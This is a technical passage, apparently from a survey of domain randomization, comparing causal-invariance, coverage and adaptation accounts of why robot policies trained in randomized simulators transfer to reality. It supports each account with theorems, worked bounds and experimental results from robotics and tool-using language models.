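As the CartPole example showed, a policy needs more than the parents of the current reward. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes the causal variables in reinforcement learning as the ancestors of the return, and those in regression as the parents of the target.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the ancestors are sufficient for a family of block MDPs, the environments described earlier that share their states and physics but produce different observations. They make the following assumptions:

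- The observation is a list of variables and determines the underlying state.
- The variables at one time step influence only the reward at that step and the variables at the next, and given the present, the next values are independent of one another.
- Each environment is an intervention on a single variable.

Let S contain every variable that the reward directly depends on and all their ancestors. The theorem states that keeping only S gives a "model-irrelevance" state abstraction, so a policy can discard everything else without losing relevant information. According to *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), such an abstraction merges two observations only if they are bisimilar, so bisimilarity can be used to test what a representation may discard.

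Two observations that agree on every variable in S give the same reward, because S contains everything that affects it. They also give the same probabilities for the next values of the variables in S, because those values depend only on their parents, which are also ancestors of the reward and therefore in S. The same argument applies at each later step. This proof doesn't work if S contains only the parents of the reward, because their own parents may be missing from S.

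For the robot arm, the reward depends on the distance between the gripper and the mug. The gripper's next position depends on the angles and velocities of the joints, so S includes these too. The table's colour influences none of these variables. The kind of room influences where the mug starts but not how anything moves afterwards, so a policy that observes the mug's position doesn't need the kind of room as an input.

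To find S from data, Zhang and colleagues run invariant causal prediction on the reward, then on each variable it returns, until no new variables appear. The paper's appendix requires every intervention to fall outside the ancestors of the reward, so that the environments share the same physics. But invariant causal prediction returns an empty set if nothing upstream of its target ever changes, so the method needs interventions that the block MDP excludes.

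Zhang and colleagues' linear experiment has three variables, of which the first two belong in the abstraction, and the training environments change the noise on all three. The method correctly kept the first two. A model trained on those two had no generalization error when the experimenters set the third variable to new values, while ordinary regression put some weight on the third and made large errors. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when the interventions reach the ancestors, their method still finds the right variables, but the result is no longer a valid abstraction across all the environments together.

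One possible solution is to vary where episodes start. If the mug starts mostly on the left in one environment and mostly on the right in another, the distribution of a relevant variable changes while the physics stays the same. Randomizing the mug's position in the same way in every environment would not change that distribution. The condition's converse is that a variable the designer leaves fixed throughout training can enter the abstraction unnoticed.

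For representations that a network learns from pixels, the paper gives an error bound instead of a guarantee of finding S:

$$\left| Q^{\pi}(x, a) - \bar{Q}^{\pi}(\phi(x), a) \right| \leq \frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1 - \gamma}$$

The left side is the error in the predicted return from taking action a in observation x and then following the policy π. $J_R$ is the largest error in the predicted reward, $J_D$ is the largest error in the predicted next state, and L limits how fast the value can change between similar states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, dividing by the denominator multiplies the errors by 100. More importantly, $J_R$ and $J_D$ are worst cases over all observations, including those from environments outside training, so small errors on the training images do not by themselves make the bound small.

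### Separating content from style

Another approach compares pairs of images that show the same thing in different ways. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, suppose that an image x comes from two groups of hidden variables, content c and style s:

$$x = f(c, s) \qquad\qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

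The second image, $\tilde{x}$, is the augmented one. Content is defined only by the pairs, as everything that is always identical in both images, and style is everything that may change between them. Content may influence style, as when a hare's fur matches its surroundings, so the two needn't be independent. Augmentation is then a soft intervention on style that leaves the rest of that scene unchanged.

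With a simulator, one could freeze the arm and the mug, render the scene, change the table and the lamp, and render it again. The network g then trains on such pairs without any labels, by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \left\| g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \right\|^2 \right] - H\big(g(x)\big)$$

The first term penalizes differences between the representations of the two images. On its own, it would let the network represent every image by the same number. The entropy H prevents this by rewarding representations that are spread out. By the theorem, the best network outputs h(c) for some invertible function h, so its output contains all the information about the content "block" c and nothing else. The output may still mix individual content variables, such as the mug's position and the joint angles.

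The theorem requires a smooth, invertible renderer and a hidden distribution that gives positive density to almost every combination of content and style. The network's output must also have as many dimensions as the content. In the experiments, an output with more dimensions also encoded some style, and one with fewer lost some content.

The remaining condition, and the important one for randomization, is that every style variable must have some chance of changing, either alone or with others, and the changes must be able to reach every value in some neighbourhood of the current one. If the network's output still depended on the lamp's brightness, slightly different brightnesses would give different outputs for the same scene, and the first term of the loss would be positive. The argument fails if brightness never changes. It also fails if brightness and hue always change together in a fixed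 relation, because the network could then respond to some combination of them that stays constant.

Ordinary domain randomization doesn't meet the theorem's requirements even when it varies every nuisance widely. It usually changes the scene and the nuisances together from one episode to the next, so it produces no matched pairs, and its loss doesn't compare representations. A simulator could supply the pairs easily, but the training method would have to change.

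von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the difference between changing a scene and editing its picture. They made a dataset of rendered images showing seven kinds of object, trained networks on pairs, and then checked how well a simple classifier could identify the object from the representation. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| What differed within a pair | Accuracy after re-rendering | Accuracy after editing the image |
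|---|---|---|
| colour | 100% | 42% |
| position (edit: large or small crop) | 100% | 28% or 14% |
| rotation | 100% | 33% |
| position and colour (edit: large or small crop with colour distortion) | 100% | 97% or 100% |

The results favour rendering interventions, at least for this kind of training. After training on small crops alone, the representation encoded the background's hue perfectly but contained no information about the object's class, position or colour. Cropping doesn't change the background's hue, so the network could match the pairs by hue and ignore the object. Adding colour distortion removed this shortcut. A similar trend appeared, with some caveats, on a dataset of over a million real images of objects moved by a robotic arm.

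The experiment also shows that "content" can leave out information a task needs. When the two renderings in a pair had the object in different positions, the representation retained little information about its position (an R² of 0.16, where 1 would be perfect). That doesn't matter for naming the object, but a robot needs to know where the object is to grasp it. The theorem guarantees that the network keeps whatever the designer held fixed, whether or not the task needs it.

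### Weak interventions and hidden confounders

The content-style theorem describes a perfect network trained on ideal pairs. Akbar and colleagues require only that the edits described earlier reduce the bias from a hidden confounder, not eliminate it. They measure this bias by the causal excess risk, which is how much greater a predictor's loss is than that of the true outcome function f when someone sets the inputs independently of their usual causes.

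They relate augmentation to instrumental variables, a standard tool in economics. An instrument is a source of variation that changes the input, affects the outcome only through the input, and has no connection with the hidden confounder. The random parameter of an edit, such as the angle of a rotation, meets these conditions. But an instrument must also carry information about the outcome, and a rotation that doesn't affect the outcome carries none. Akbar and colleagues call such a variable "IV-like". It cannot identify f by itself, so they combine the instrumental-variable loss with the ordinary one:

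$$R_{\text{IVL}}(h) = R_{\text{IV}}(h) + \alpha R_{\text{ERM}}(h)$$

The puck example shows what this does. Suppose an edit adds random noise with variance v to each recorded streak length. The distance depends on the push and not on the streak, so the edit leaves the outcome function unchanged. The best pooled predictor then gives the streak a weight of

$$\frac{1}{2 + v}$$

The weight is 0.5 without added noise and 0.1 with a variance of 8. It keeps shrinking as the noise grows but never reaches zero, because the noisy record still contains some information about the true streak. The combined loss changes the weight to

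$$\frac{1}{2 + (1 + 1/\alpha)\,v}$$

With α = 0.1, this has the same effect as making the noise variance 11 times larger, so the weight falls from 0.1 to about 0.011. This fits the paper's description of the method as simulating a worst-case version of the augmentation.

A simulator can replace the streak with one that is independent of the puck, which works better than adding noise. The best weight on the streak is then exactly zero, even under pooled training. Randomizing a nuisance around its original value is therefore a weaker intervention than drawing a new value independently, and how much weaker depends on the range.

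Even a predictor that recovers f is guaranteed to be the best worst-case predictor only for interventions that keep the inputs within the range of the training data.

### Three meanings of "causal feature"

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) aims to bring results of this kind under one principle. The vocabulary these results share can mislead, because "causal feature" may mean a parent of the target, an ancestor of the reward, or an effect of the label.

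For Peters and colleagues, the relevant variable is a parent of the target, like the push that moves the puck. More distant ancestors may not qualify, because if a regression uses an indirect cause and omits the direct one, an intervention on the direct cause will change the regression. But Zhang and colleagues also need the distant ancestors, since a policy that observes the gripper's position but not its velocity cannot predict where the gripper will be next.

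In image classification, the useful features are often effects of the label. In Ilse and colleagues' graph, being a cow causes an animal to have the shape of a cow, and the classifier infers the label from the shape. Invariant causal prediction would exclude the shape for the same reason that it excludes the puck's streak. But the shape is still useful because its relation to the label is stable, while the streak's relation can change if the streak is drawn differently.

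Even this distinction depends on what the label means, which Arjovsky and colleagues discuss in an imaginary conversation between two students. The label caused the image if it is the digit the writer had in mind, but the image caused the label if it is the answer an annotator gave after looking at the image. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), invariant risk minimization did no better than pooled training on coloured digits whose label had no causal parents.

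A feature can also be an unstable predictor of the label even if the label produces it in the same way in every environment. Suppose a policy's reading of a target's position is correct 80% of the time, and targets are equally often on the left and the right. When the reading is "right", the policy should go right. In a building where 90% of the targets are on the left, the reading is just as accurate, but when it is "right", the target is actually on the left 69% of the time, so the policy should go left. If the reading were always correct, the frequency of left and right targets would make no difference.

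For image-based control, the ancestors of the reward are the right definition of what a policy should retain, but the policy cannot observe them directly. It receives pixels, which are effects of the state, and must infer their causes, as a classifier does. The two meanings are compatible when each image determines the state, which is why Zhang and colleagues assume it. Peters and colleagues' definition, a parent of the target, suits imitation learning better, where the target is a demonstrator's action and its parents are whatever the demonstrator responded to.

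This definition separates visual randomization from dynamics randomization. The table's colour is not an ancestor of the reward, so a policy can discard it. A puck's mass and a joint's friction are ancestors because they affect how every action changes the state. When they vary between episodes, the theory doesn't justify ignoring them, and a single camera image usually doesn't show their values.

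## The coverage account: the real world as one more sample from the training distribution

Policies trained with random masses and frictions do transfer to real robots. The coverage account, an older explanation, applies to these factors as well as to table colours. According to this account, a randomized policy works on the real robot because the real conditions are among those it was trained on, or close to them.

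### Locating objects from unrealistic images

The best-known statement of the idea comes from Tobin and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They wrote that with enough variability in the simulator, "the real world may appear to the model as ..." Mozifian and colleagues, who argue for the intervention account, introduce domain randomization in almost the same words.

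In the object-locating experiment, the simulator varied the factors described earlier and also added up to ten distractor objects and random image noise. It shifted the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box and made every texture a flat colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern.

Tobin and colleagues tested the trained networks on 480 real images of eight geometric shapes, and the average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

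Removing variation from training made the results worse. With fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene, accuracy on real images fell significantly. Without distractors in training, the error on real images rose from 1.3 to 1.5 cm when the object was alone, but from 1.8 to 7.2 cm when other objects were present. The coverage account explains this pattern well, but so does the intervention account, because a network that has never seen a distractor has not been trained to ignore one.

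Other results fit poorly with a literal reading of "just another variation". The error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so real images were harder than typical training images. Real surfaces also have grain, scratches and print, which the simulator never produced. In another test, the robot found and picked up a can of Spam among food packages in 9 of 10 trials, although the only distractors in training had been geometric shapes.

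Tobin and colleagues wrote that the real world may *appear to the model* as another variation, which allows a weaker reading. Real images may differ from every training image but still resemble them in the features the network uses. This is plausible, but it requires the network to discard grain and print, which is the kind of invariance that the intervention account tries to explain.

### Coverage in current robot training

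Coverage is still a standard rationale. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, which compares randomized factors one by one, states the goal formally:

$$\text{supp}(p_{\text{real}}) \subseteq \text{supp}(p_{\text{DR}})$$

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of values it can produce. The condition therefore requires that the randomized simulator can produce every observation that occurs in reality.

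Baik and Lee randomize many factors for a similar reason. They argue that calibration leaves some mismatch, so the policy should be exposed to a broad range of conditions. Their simulator has five kitchen layouts, 50 tables, 33 wall materials, 80 mugs and 40 bowls, and the robot can start at any obstacle-free spot in the room.

They compared their policy with π0.5, an existing VLA model, after further training on real demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations per task, π0.5 completed 67.8% of the subgoals in the mock kitchen where the demonstrations took place, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The simulator-trained policy averaged 54.4%, and Baik and Lee report that it performed consistently in all three places. (The pantry and the home tested only some of the tasks.)

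Their explanation is that human operators approach a drawer handle from a narrow set of angles, so a robot that turns slightly too far ends up in a position that no demonstration contains. The simulated approaches varied more. This fits the coverage account, but the simulated dataset was also far larger, with about 200,000 recorded movements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage.

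*Physical AI* points out that a range containing the true value is of little use if the simulator almost never samples near that value. Baik and Lee draw cabinet heights from a normal distribution with a mean of 85 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. A 97 cm cabinet is within the distribution's support, but only about 3 draws in 100,000 are at least that tall. Their main dataset uses 100 generated houses, so it probably contains no such cabinet.

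### How much coverage guarantees

A short derivation shows how the guarantee depends on sampling density. Let p(ξ) be the density from which the simulator draws its settings, as before, and let q(ξ) be the density of the same settings in the real world. Suppose that the loss is never negative and that q(ξ) ≤ K p(ξ) for every ξ. Then

$$R_{\text{real}}(\theta) = \int \ell(\theta, \xi)\, q(\xi)\, d\xi \;\leq\; K \int \ell(\theta, \xi)\, p(\xi)\, d\xi = K\, L(\theta)$$

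The average loss in the real world is at most K times the average loss in training. If a robot's loss is 1 for a failed attempt and 0 for a success, both averages are failure rates. K is at least 1, and equals 1 only when the two distributions match.

The derivation assumes that some setting of the simulator describes the real world correctly, which may not hold if the simulator omits physical effects. It also needs a finite K. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much research on changing input distributions assumes that the ratio q/p is either bounded or known exactly. If reality includes settings that the simulator never draws, no finite K exists. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that nobody can then consistently estimate the loss in the new conditions without further assumptions.

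Even with full support, K grows quickly. Suppose the simulator randomizes five independent factors uniformly, and that in reality each factor is uniform over a quarter of its training range. The real density of each factor is then four times the training density, so

$$K = 4^5 = 1024$$

If a policy fails in 0.1% of training episodes, the upper bound on its real failure rate is 102%, which guarantees nothing. To guarantee a real failure rate below 10%, the policy would have to fail less than about once in 10,000 training episodes.

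No proof can improve this bound without further assumptions. Only one training episode in 1,024 falls in the region where all five factors have realistic values. A policy that fails throughout this region and succeeds everywhere else has a training failure rate of just under 0.1% but fails every time in the real world. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) similarly warns that optimizing the average may be unacceptable when safety depends on conditions that have little weight in that average.

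Often there is only one real robot, with a single value for every parameter, which makes K infinite. Chen and colleagues deal with this by counting the simulators close to the real one. Suppose that some policy falls short of the best possible return by at most C in every simulator. The policy with the highest average return then has an average shortfall of at most C. If a share ν of the simulators is within a distance ε of the real robot, the average shortfall among them is at most C/ν, since otherwise they alone would raise the overall average above C. Chen and colleagues obtain

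$$\text{Gap} \leq \frac{C}{\nu} + L\varepsilon$$

where L limits how quickly the policy's value changes between similar simulators. If the nearby region spans a quarter of the range of each of five factors, ν is 1/1024, and the same large number returns.

Peng and colleagues randomized 95 parameters for their puck-pushing arm. If the realistic values of each parameter filled a quarter of its range, K would be about $10^{57}$, and training would never draw a fully realistic combination. Their policy transferred anyway. Some of the parameters probably mattered little, and the network may have generalized between the combinations it had seen. Transfer therefore doesn't require covering every combination, and the bound doesn't explain why the policy worked.

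### What ignoring a nuisance adds

The intervention account can remove much of this problem. Split the settings into nuisances e and factors d that affect the loss. If the policy's loss doesn't depend on e, the nuisances drop out of the integral:

$$R_{\text{real}}(\theta) = \int \ell(\theta, d)\, q(d)\, \mathrm{d}d \;\leq\; K_d\, L(\theta)$$

Here $K_d$ is the largest density ratio for the remaining factors alone. If four of the five factors are nuisances that the policy ignores, the multiplier falls from 1,024 to 4. If the policy ignores all five, the real loss equals the training loss, however different the two distributions are.

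Both accounts apply to the earlier example of the background and the target's side. The policy that follows the background fails in the 10% of training episodes where the background and the target disagree. In the building where they disagree 90% of the time, K is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The bound on the failure rate there is 9 × 10% = 90%, which is the policy's actual failure rate.

If the simulator instead chooses the background by a coin toss, K drops to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The policy that reads the target's position fails in 20% of training episodes, so coverage guarantees a failure rate of at most 36% in the new building. Randomization helps on either account, but the causal argument gives the exact failure rate, 20%, because this policy's errors don't depend on the background.

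Since training tests whether the policy ignores a nuisance only at the values that the simulator produces, coverage remains relevant even for wallpaper.

The coverage account also spares the designer from needing a causal graph or deciding which factors are irrelevant. The bound applies to a puck's mass in the same way as to a table's colour. The account also shows where transfer may fail, because the guarantee doesn't hold outside the randomized ranges. For a policy to perform on the target, the ranges must include the target's true dynamics, the policy must have a low training loss, and the simulator must sample often enough near those dynamics. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) goes too far in stating that the first condition is enough.

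In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied coverage directly by training three learning algorithms on simulated control tasks with five levels of randomization, from none to very wide ranges. They then tested the algorithms in simulators with shifted physics. The test settings were outside the two narrowest training distributions, partly outside the middle one, and inside the two widest. If coverage alone determined transfer, performance would improve as the ranges widened until they included the test settings. All three algorithms could benefit from randomization, but the effect depended on the task, the algorithm, the breadth of training and the test conditions.

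### Randomized training for tool-using language models

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) extends the coverage argument from robotics to language models that call software tools such as search functions or databases. Test tasks usually have clean instructions and reliable tools, while real users make typing errors and real services time out. Zhou and colleagues treat this difference as a sim-to-real gap and propose training on a wider range of conditions, so that deployment is less likely to fall outside them.

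Their benchmark starts from 199 single-turn tasks and applies 22 types of disturbance, each based on a documented software fault or a published study. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and 20 open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the results don't describe the strongest current agents. Disturbed wording lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Misleading information about which tool to choose lowered it by about 40 points on average, and errors while a tool was running lowered it by about 30. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

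Zhou and colleagues then trained a model with 3 billion parameters on disturbed tasks and compared it with the same model trained on clean ones. They left runtime errors out of the training data. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost under each kind of disturbance.

| Disturbance | In the randomized training? | Loss after clean training | Loss after randomized training |
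|---|---|---|---|
| typing errors and rewording | yes | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| duplicate or very similar tools | yes | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| misleading tool names, costs or speeds | yes | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| runtime errors | no | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Both models were about 64% accurate on clean tasks. The third row is what we would expect from coverage. The second row shows that coverage can be useless if the model doesn't learn to handle its training data, since K times a high training loss is still high. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell the duplicate tools apart.

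The improvement on runtime errors is more surprising, because the model never trained on them. Failed cases fell from 808 to 702, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to persistence. The randomized model less often gave up without calling a tool, though it made slightly more wrong calls. The coverage account is compatible with this improvement but doesn't predict it.

A further experiment separates the two effects. On tasks with misleading tool information, the clean-trained model was 18.8% accurate. Training on the first two kinds of disturbance in the table raised this to 23.0%, and a training set of the same size that also contained misleading information raised it to 30.3%. Direct coverage therefore added more accuracy than the general benefit of disturbed training did.

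### The cost of wide ranges

Wide ranges make learning harder, so designers cannot simply make every range enormous. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) compared fixed ranges with ranges that grew as the policy improved, on the task of turning a block in a robot hand. Training took longer with wider fixed ranges, and the policy trained with growing ranges transferred well to another simulator much sooner. The paper suggests that if the task is hard enough and the ranges wide enough, a policy starting from scratch may never succeed often enough to learn from its rewards.

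Training can also include too many easy settings and too few hard ones. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) trained policies to land a simulated spacecraft whose engine strength varied from 8 to 20. Weak engines were the hardest to control, and policies trained uniformly over the range failed with them, even though training had included them. Policies trained with a method that learned to sample the more informative settings performed nearly as well as an expert.

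Wide ranges can make a policy too cautious even when training works perfectly. Suppose a robot must push a puck a distance of 1, and the puck slides a distance of gu, where u is the strength of the push and g is the slipperiness of the table. The policy doesn't know g, which has a mean of 1 and a variance of s² in training. Its average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(gu - 1)^2\big] = (1 + s^2)\,u^2 - 2u + 1$$

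and the push that minimizes it is

$$u = \frac{1}{1 + s^2}$$

When the standard deviation rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the best push falls from 0.99 to 0.8, and the puck stops 20% short on an average table. The policy pushes gently because overshooting on slippery tables incurs a large penalty.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that the error in a walking robot's forward speed was 0.345 metres per second after training with narrow randomization ranges, 0.201 with intermediate ranges and 0.265 with wide ones. The intermediate ranges had been tuned for this robot, so it is unsurprising that they gave the smallest error. Errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed between the ranges, which suggests that the right width depends on what the robot has to do.

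*Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) likewise warns that overly broad ranges can slow training and favour risk-averse behaviour, while no range is certain to contain the real system. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important dynamics first, then randomizing over what remains uncertain. Measurement allows narrower ranges that still include the real robot, which lowers K and reduces the need for caution. The robot could also do some of the measuring itself. If it gave the puck a small test push and observed how far the puck slid, it could choose the right force for that table.

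## The adaptation account: policies that infer hidden parameters

According to the adaptation account, a randomized policy transfers because it infers the current conditions and adjusts to them. If friction changes between episodes, a policy that can infer the friction from the results of its actions earns more reward than one that can't, so training favours it. On the real robot, the same policy then adjusts to the real friction. This would explain transfer for the factors that the intervention account leaves out, such as friction, mass and delay.

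### A block on an unknown surface

Suppose a robot has to slide a block onto a mark ten times in a row. Each attempt is one short push from the same starting place. The block begins to move when the force of the push exceeds μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction, m is the block's mass (1 kg) and g is the acceleration due to gravity (about 10 m/s²). μ is 0.2 in half of the episodes and 0.8 in the other half, but the two surfaces look identical.

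The block therefore starts moving at 2 newtons (N) on the slippery surface and at 8 N on the rough one. Suppose also that a push more than 2 N above the surface's threshold sends the block past the mark.

| Push | Slippery surface (μ = 0.2) | Rough surface (μ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 N | reaches the mark | does not move |
| 6 N | overshoots | does not move |
| 9 N | overshoots | reaches the mark |

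The two versions of the task are not bisimilar, because the same push from the same position earns a reward on one surface and not on the other. Repainting the table was safe because the correct action stayed the same, which isn't true here. The correct action also changes with mass, because doubling the block's mass doubles the force needed to move it. Delay changes when the robot must act. To stop a sliding puck, it must send its command earlier if its arm responds later.

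A policy without memory receives the same observation before every attempt. No force works on both surfaces, so the policy succeeds in at most 5 of 10 attempts on average, even if it chooses forces at random. If training instead penalized the squared difference from the ideal push, the best memoryless policy would push with 6 N, the average of 3 N and 9 N, and fail on both surfaces.

A policy with memory can start with 3 N. If the block reaches the mark, the policy keeps using 3 N, and if the block stays still, it switches to 9 N. It succeeds in all ten attempts on the slippery surface and nine of ten on the rough one. Nobody has to program the test push, because a policy earns a higher average reward by making it.

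Some changes in physics don't require adaptation. If a raised edge behind the mark stopped the block, a 9 N push would work on both surfaces. The two versions still wouldn't be bisimilar, because a 3 N push would have different results in each. But one memoryless policy would be best in both.

### What memory can guarantee

Chen and colleagues use the term "latent MDP" for this situation, in which a hidden MDP stays fixed for a whole episode. A single known MDP has a best policy that depends only on the current state, but the best policy for a latent MDP generally depends on the whole history of states and actions.

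Their theorems concern the policy with the highest average return over all the simulators. The C/ν bound from the coverage account limits this policy's loss if some comparison policy loses at most C in every simulator. With M equally likely simulators, one of which matches the real robot, the limit is MC, so the proof only needs a comparison policy with a small C. When the simulators are clearly different, the proof constructs a policy that tries informative actions, eliminates the simulators that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the remaining simulator.

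The block example has two simulators, and the test push uses at most one attempt. For an episode of any length, the bound is therefore two lost attempts, while a memoryless policy loses half of its attempts on average.

Some simulators may be too similar to tell apart. For that case, Chen and colleagues prove

$$\text{Gap} = O\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right)$$

where H is the number of steps and D limits the expected time needed to get from any state to any other. The loss grows more slowly than the episode, so the loss per step approaches zero. They also show that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$ on every such problem.

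The bound on D means that the policy can recover from its mistakes. Without this assumption, the loss can grow in proportion to H. For example, a robot that drops an object and can't retrieve it has no chance to use what it learned from the mistake. The theorem also assumes that one of the simulators matches the real world exactly, although a version for infinite sets of simulators only needs some of them to be close.

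The bound is also too loose to predict a real robot's performance. With 100 simulators and a D of 10, if we ignore the unstated constant, it doesn't fall below the largest possible loss until H reaches about 2.6 billion steps, or more than six years at 12.5 decisions per second. The theory supports the adaptation account by showing why memory changes how the loss grows, but it doesn't explain how a robot adapts within seconds. More recent theory, such as *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), still uses the latent MDP and policies that depend on history.

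### Do trained policies adapt?

Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory in their puck experiment. One policy used an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries memory from step to step. Another had no internal memory but received the eight previous states and actions as extra inputs. During training, a separate network that estimated future rewards received the true physical parameters, but the policies did not.

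| Policy, trained with randomized dynamics | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| memoryless | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| with the eight previous states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The results favour memory, but the 22-point difference on the real arm is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

Memory may also help without identifying any physical parameter. The simulator added fresh sensor noise at every step, and a policy that combines several readings can cancel some of it. When Peng and colleagues trained the LSTM policy without sensor noise, its success rate on the real arm fell from 89% to 25%. Training without random variation in the time between actions reduced it to 29%. Fixing the puck's friction reduced it only to 48%, and fixing the masses of the arm segments only to 64%. The two largest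 drops came from removing factors that changed at every step. However, the amount of timing variation stayed fixed within an episode, so a policy could in principle have inferred it.

They also attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which changed how it slid, and the LSTM policy still succeeded in 91% of trials. They report no results for a memoryless policy under the same conditions, so this test doesn't show whether the LSTM adapted or had learned a robust way of pushing.

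OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) tested both randomization and memory on a harder task, in which a robot hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another. Each trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent more than 80 seconds on a target, or reached 50 successes. The table gives the median number of successes over ten trials on the real hand.

| Policy | Randomization in training | Median successes |
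|---|---|---|
| LSTM | everything | 13 |
| LSTM | everything except sensor noise | 8.5 |
| LSTM | everything except physical parameters | 2 |
| LSTM | everything except added effects that the simulator omits | 2 |
| LSTM | nothing | 0 |
| memoryless (two versions) | everything | 3 and 3.5 |

The evidence for randomization is stronger than the evidence for memory. The researchers alternated between the five LSTM policies on the same robot, so wear and repairs are unlikely to explain the differences. They tested the memoryless policies at other times. This is a serious weakness, because when *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* tested the same LSTM policy again on updated hardware, its median fell from 13 to 2. Changes in the equipment can therefore have as large an effect as memory appears to have in this comparison.

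The simulated comparison avoids this problem. Without randomization, the LSTM and memoryless policies learned equally quickly and reached the same performance, while with full randomization the LSTM did better. Memory therefore helped only when conditions varied, as the adaptation account predicts, though some of the benefit may again have come from filtering noise. After five seconds of simulated handling, a predictor using the LSTM's internal state also correctly classified the block as larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

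### Erasing the memory of a robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* aimed to produce a policy that adapts by training it in more varied simulations. Its method, automatic domain randomization, starts with a single calibrated simulator. It repeatedly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range and measures the policy's performance there. It widens the range if the policy does well and narrows it if the policy does badly. The researchers hypothesized that a network with limited capacity cannot memorize a separate solution for every setting, so it will learn a general way to infer the current setting.

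Training with wider ranges improved transfer. On the block task, a policy trained this way achieved a median of 11.5 successes on the real hand, compared with 1 for a policy trained for the same time with hand-tuned ranges. On the cube, the best policy completed the 43 moves of a full scramble in 2 of 10 trials, with a cube whose built-in sensors measured the angles of its faces. However, wider ranges are more likely to include the real hand's properties, and all of these policies had memory, so the results are equally compatible with the coverage account.

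A more direct test of adaptation used 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average, and later ones took about 4 seconds. The researchers measured times only in trials that reached all 50 flips, so that early failures in difficult simulators would not be mistaken for learning.

They then interrupted the trials after the 10th and 30th flips. When they erased the LSTM's memory but left the physics unchanged, the next flip took longer, and then the policy sped up again. When they changed the physics but left the memory intact, the policy also slowed down, and it failed more often than after losing its memory. We would expect this if the memory contained an estimate of the physics, because acting on a wrong estimate can be worse than having none. The coverage account alone gives no reason to expect this pattern.

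Erasing the memory probably removed other information too. The policy received positions but not velocities, so it needed memory to determine how the cube was moving. But it could recover this information within a few steps, whereas it took several flips to reach full speed at the start of a trial. Part of that initial slowness came from random starting positions, which explains why erasing the memory slowed the policy less.

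The researchers also trained small networks to predict physical parameters from the policy's internal state. Predictions were close to chance at the start of a trial. Accuracy later rose above 80% for the cube's size but only to 50–60% for its mass. The internal state contained more information about mass in the block task, which the researchers attribute to the policy tossing the block, where mass matters more. These results suggest that policies store the parameters that matter for the task. However, a larger cube also keeps the fingers farther apart, so the networks may have inferred its size from the current grip instead of a stored estimate.

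### Walking without randomized dynamics

A policy trained in one fixed simulator can work on a real robot, which we would not expect if transfer depended on learning to infer physical parameters. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained small memoryless networks to control a four-legged robot, the Laikago, without randomizing its dynamics. The real robot walked, trotted and paced without further training. It could carry an extra 10 kg while trotting or 8 kg while pacing, and it tolerated a delay of 16 milliseconds, compared with its typical delay of under 4 milliseconds.

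Direct transfer had failed in earlier research with the same robot model, and Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to two of their design choices. Their policy received an estimate of the body's velocity, and their motors had low stiffness, so they pulled only gently towards their target angles. Without the velocity estimate, the pacing robot often fell sideways. With four times the motor stiffness, the trotting policy failed. Randomizing the dynamics didn't fix either problem.

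The Laikago case resembles that of the block with a raised edge behind the mark, because one way of responding works for a wide range of masses and delays. The robot's controller also had some memory outside the network, in the Kalman filter that estimated its velocity by combining new sensor readings with an estimate based on earlier ones.

Unnecessary randomization was sometimes harmful. It reduced the trotting robot's top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. With simulated pacing policies that lacked velocity estimates, it cut the extra load the robot could carry from 18 to 9 kg, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. But when Xie and colleagues randomized only the delay, up to 20 milliseconds, the longest delay the policy could handle rose from 17 to 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the real robot.

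These results show that randomized dynamics can be unnecessary, and that randomization can't compensate for a missing input or unsuitable motor control. They are weaker evidence about adaptation, because a memoryless policy has to compromise when conditions vary, and a recurrent policy might not have lost speed. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that training adaptive policies requires randomization, although the examples they cite vary the terrain instead of the robot. They also expect a larger sim-to-real gap for running and jumping.

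### Teaching a policy to use its history

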